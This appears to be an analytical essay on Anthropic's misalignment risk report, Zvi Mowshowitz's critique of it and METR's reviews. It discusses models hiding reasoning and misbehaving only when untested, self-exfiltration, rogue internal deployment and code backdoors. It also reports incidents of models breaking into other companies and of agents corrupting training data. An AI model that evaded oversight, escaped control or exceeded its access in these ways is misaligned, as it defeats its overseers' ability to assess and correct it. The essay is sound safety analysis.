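| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
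| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls the formulas accounting identities, which are true by definition and of little use unless somebody can measure the terms. He is right that the formulas don't measure anything, but they let a reviewer see which claim supports which factor. They also let a reviewer see that the safety of a pervasively misaligned model would depend on an entry of "somewhat low" in the last column.

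That last column is also the easiest to get wrong. As in an event tree, each factor has to describe only the cases that reach it, and unknown pervasive misalignment has by definition gone unnoticed through training and testing. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because a company is unlikely to have limited the harm from something it failed to detect. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", but the safeguards' record against known misalignment is poor evidence even for that.

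He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it realises that it has a lot to gain. Such a model would look well behaved in every test and be most dangerous in use.

### Whether models can hide what they do

Claim 1 has no place in the formulas, but most of the other claims depend on it. In Claim 1, Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine deliberately the methods the company uses to assess and restrain them. As Mowshowitz summarises the evidence, the models are bad at four things:

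- reasoning in ways that people can't read
- leaving things out of their written reasoning
- disguising their actions
- choosing the right moments to misbehave

He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he cautions that this evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

Claim 3 shows how much depends on Claim 1. Anthropic offers four arguments against unknown pervasive misalignment. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and the way the company trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic argues that together they make it "very unlikely".

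If each argument cut the probability to a fifth, four independent ones would cut it 625-fold. But the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both assume that a misaligned model would have shown signs of it. If models can hide misalignment, both arguments lose most of their force at once, which is a common-cause failure. Anthropic also said it was less confident in the experiments with bad training after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

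Some invented numbers show the effect on the total. Count a full catastrophe as a harm of 1, and multiply probability, harm and the share not prevented:

| Misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0002 | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
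| Total | 0.00035 | 0.0145 |

The total is about 41 times as high in the last column. If there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.00035 + 0.1 × 0.0145, or about 0.0018. That is about five times the figure if Claim 1 is true, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the case where the claim is false.

Anthropic is open about this dependence. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many other claims would then fail. The overall rating should therefore carry no more confidence than Claim 1.

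### Claim 7: "Threat modeling is sufficient"

In Claim 7, Anthropic argues that R_unlisted is low. The argument takes up about two pages, compared with about 12 for Claim 3. It is essentially that the company has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways are the ones it could find, and that each is either unlikely or likely to be caught or limited before it does great harm.

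The last part of that argument covers only the eight pathways. To extend it to others, a reader must also accept that careful people would have found any others that mattered, or that whatever stops the eight would stop the rest. Mowshowitz says that throughout the chapter, Anthropic picks the clearest or strongest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and concludes that the danger as a whole is unlikely. This is an argument from bounding scenarios, and it fails if a weaker-looking form is easier to carry out.

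Anthropic has also come to claim more for the list. In 2025 it called its pathways the "most salient" ones and included a short section on others, and the summary of Bowman's talk calls them "representative". In 2026 Anthropic listed one fewer pathway and called its threat modelling "sufficient".

Anthropic's definitions make Claim 7 more important than its length suggests. By Mowshowitz's account, misalignment counts as "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Claims 3 and 4 formally cover only severe misalignment, so Claim 7 alone has to cover misalignment that could cause a catastrophe only in some other way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also relies on Claim 7 when it narrows the irreversible threats to two, self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment. If there is a third irreversible threat, nobody has analysed how to stop it.

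Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary, and "not a bad list of plausible things to go wrong". He objects that Anthropic wrote down eight dangers and then explained how it had dealt with each. Success against those dangers would be good evidence about unexpected ones only if the eight were a "held out test set", like the scenarios that the example company's reviewer kept back from its engineers.

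The best reply is that most of Anthropic's case isn't specific to the eight pathways. If a model has no dangerous goals and can't hide its actions, that is also reassuring about pathways nobody has imagined, however "severe" is formally defined.

In the pilot, though, Anthropic found the general claims much less reassuring about leaks than about long, complicated plans. The same would probably be true of an unlisted pathway that takes only one step.

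**If Claim 1 is false**, the eight pathways are still real possibilities, but there is much less reason to think they are the only ones that matter. Anthropic has a growing record of what its models do, and the absence of a ninth pathway from it is some evidence that none exists. That evidence is weaker if a model can hide its actions, because the model could follow a ninth pathway without leaving a trace in the record.

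### Claim 8 and the move from "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. In its April update on Mythos Preview, the company kept that rating but said the risk was higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low". It separately changed its February rating for weapons after finding the gap in its contractor filters.

Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company did not say that its main argument had failed. As Mowshowitz reads the report, Anthropic thought the arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

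Anthropic was right to raise the rating, but the incidents that led it to do so also count against Claim 7, because none of the eight pathways describes a model breaking into an unrelated company during a test. The incidents were far from catastrophic, so they don't prove that a catastrophic pathway is missing, but they are a reason to raise R_unlisted in particular.

Mowshowitz also points out that the total risk could not be "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low in Claim 8, and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic supports that rating by arguing that a capable backdoor would be hard to build in without detection, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz answers that somebody might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than intended. For instance, a rival who wanted only to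 make a model unreliable might make it dangerous.

He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", although he agrees that catastrophic harm in the near term is clearly still unlikely. That disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", but the point about the sum holds under any definition.

### What METR accepted and what it could see

METR has reviewed this line of reports since the pilot, but with very different access each time:

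| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | Not compared here |
| Early 2026, Opus 4.6 report | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to questions | Not compared here |
| October 2026, misalignment chapter | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
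| November 2026, automated-research chapter | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information |

For the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment on both the argument and whether the redactions were appropriate, so METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was partly a check on the material withheld from the public.

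METR reviewed the February 11, 2026, version of the report on Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on March 3. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found most of the evidence clearly presented. It considered several subclaims weak and had the doubts described earlier about alignment tests. It based part of its confidence on customers having used the model for weeks without a major incident.

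That was reasonable evidence at the time, but Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in happened during a test rather than customer use, so it doesn't contradict METR's observation, but it shows that a few weeks without known incidents can't establish much.

The October review covers the August list. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and during the company's review of the text METR changed only minor points of wording and method, not its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

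A review based only on the report can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented. It is a poor test of Claim 7, because a pathway that Anthropic overlooked would also be missing from the report METR read.

METR had much better access when it reviewed a different chapter. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic said these models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but METR found it plausible that they already had. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Those terms would suit a review of the pathway list too. METR expects different terms for future work.

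### Harm that nobody intended

Mowshowitz's other main objection is that the threat model leaves out incidental harm. In his account, OpenAI's agents accidentally corrupted part of the training process, which also corrupted what was in effect safety research. The result could be as bad as a model deliberately sabotaging the research, the second pathway on Anthropic's list.

Anthropic's definitions partly address this. Mowshowitz himself reports that the August definition of "harm-inducing" includes harm the model did not intend. Anthropic's April update likewise counted the side effects of misaligned actions and excluded only honest mistakes. A model that knowingly broke a rule to finish a task, and damaged safety data in the process, would therefore count. Anthropic also renamed several pathways to match, replacing the "sabotage" of the 2025 names with "undermining" in August 2026.

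Honest mistakes are still excluded, which matters for the example agent. If the agent knew that it was forbidden to copy weights outside the network and did so anyway to save time, that would be misalignment, and the theft that followed would count. If it sincerely believed the rented computer was an approved one, the same theft would result from an honest mistake and would not count even towards R_unlisted, because the total covers only misaligned computations.

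In both cases, the company would lose the same weights and need to close the same network route. If a separate document covers mistakes, a named person should be responsible for cases that are hard to classify.

### The list as a set of failure scenarios

Anthropic draws its boundary more clearly than most. It defines its terms, includes unreleased models and specifies which models each analysis covers. In the pilot, it extended its conclusions to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and a safety case should state its limits in the same way.

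Each pathway is a family of scenarios. "Code backdoors", for example, names a method and a purpose but gives no starting event, no sequence and no safeguard that has to fail. To make it a failure scenario, an analyst would have to specify which software the model was changing, who approved the change, and how a later model would find and use the flaw. A reviewer could then ask how reliable each safeguard is. For this pathway, however, Anthropic wrote that mitigation should be possible and that "we would invest the resources necessary if required". Mowshowitz asks what would make the investment necessary, and asks for a commitment to act when that happens.

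All eight pathways also begin with a misaligned model, and none begins with a missing or switched-off safeguard, as the contractor-filter gap did. The August formulas represent safeguards only by a single number, the share of harm they fail to prevent. They therefore can't show that two safeguards share a weakness, or that a safeguard works in one place and is absent from another.

Between October 2025 and August 2026 the list lost one pathway and gained none, while Anthropic's models became much more capable and agents at OpenAI began to pool what they had learned. A stable list can be a good sign if people have tried hard to add to it. With the access it had in November, METR could look for missing pathways by writing its own list before reading Anthropic's eight. If METR also found eight and only four were on both lists, the capture–recapture estimate would be 16 pathways in total, four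 of them on neither list.
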